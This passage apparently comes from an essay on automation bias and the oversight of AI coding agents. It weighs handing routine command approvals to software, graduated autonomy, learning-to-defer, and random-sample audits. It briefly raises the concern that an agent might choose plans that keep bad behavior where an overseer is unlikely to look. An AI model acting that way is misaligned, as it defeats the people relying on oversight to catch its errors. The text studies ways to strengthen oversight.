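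Awareness of automation bias may not do much to fill this gap, because reviewers who know about the bias still need time to examine each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Urging people to be attentive didn't help in Mackworth's experiments.

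The article also covers only high-risk systems, so a developer who approves commands from an ordinary coding agent will usually be outside it.

### Leaving routine approvals to software

There is a good case for taking routine approvals away from people. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked dangerous commands far more often than the testers did. Bengio and colleagues think people can't approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. They favor graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. Software also doesn't get bored, and a person who sees only unusual requests has more reason to read them.

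This case holds even if making decisions never uses up judgment, because most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command early in a session. But the employer gives up some control. In the insurance example, the reviewer can't catch the two frauds that the filter approves, however skilled or rested they are. If fraudsters work out what the filter lets through, they will send more of it. Mitchell and colleagues raise a similar concern that agents might choose plans that keep bad behavior where an overseer is unlikely to look. An automated check could have the same weakness, especially if it is built on the same model as the agent and makes the same mistakes.

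Learning-to-defer methods add another risk because they shift more decisions to the AI system when a person's accuracy appears to drop. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces human oversight if the system is wrong, and say that experts should remain able to override it. Graduated autonomy has a related problem if the evidence of reliability is that people approved nearly everything the agent did. Careless reviewers would make any agent look reliable, so an employer needs to test reviewers with planted errors or audit their approvals before relaxing the rules.

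The effect on reviewers' skill is harder to weigh because there is little evidence about it. A reviewer who no longer sees ordinary claims may gradually forget what an honest one looks like. But if she was approving requests without reading them, she would lose little skill by handing them to software, provided she uses some of the time saved to do the underlying work herself.

An employer can recover some of the lost control by sending the reviewer a random sample of the claims the filter approved. Suppose our claims reviewer reads 15 of the 150 approved claims each day, mixed in with her usual 50. On average she will come across one missed fraud every five days, so within a few months the employer can roughly estimate how many the filter misses. She also keeps seeing ordinary claims. Even on the first curve from Zhang and colleagues, her average accuracy over 65 claims is about 97.5%, and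 she catches about as many frauds as she did with 50.

Sampling finds mistakes after they happen, so it suits actions that someone can reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that a user can undo them together. With that protection, an employer can reasonably let software approve an edit to a file that has a backup. A command that deletes the only copy should still wait for a person, who needs a clear description of what it will do and enough time to read it.
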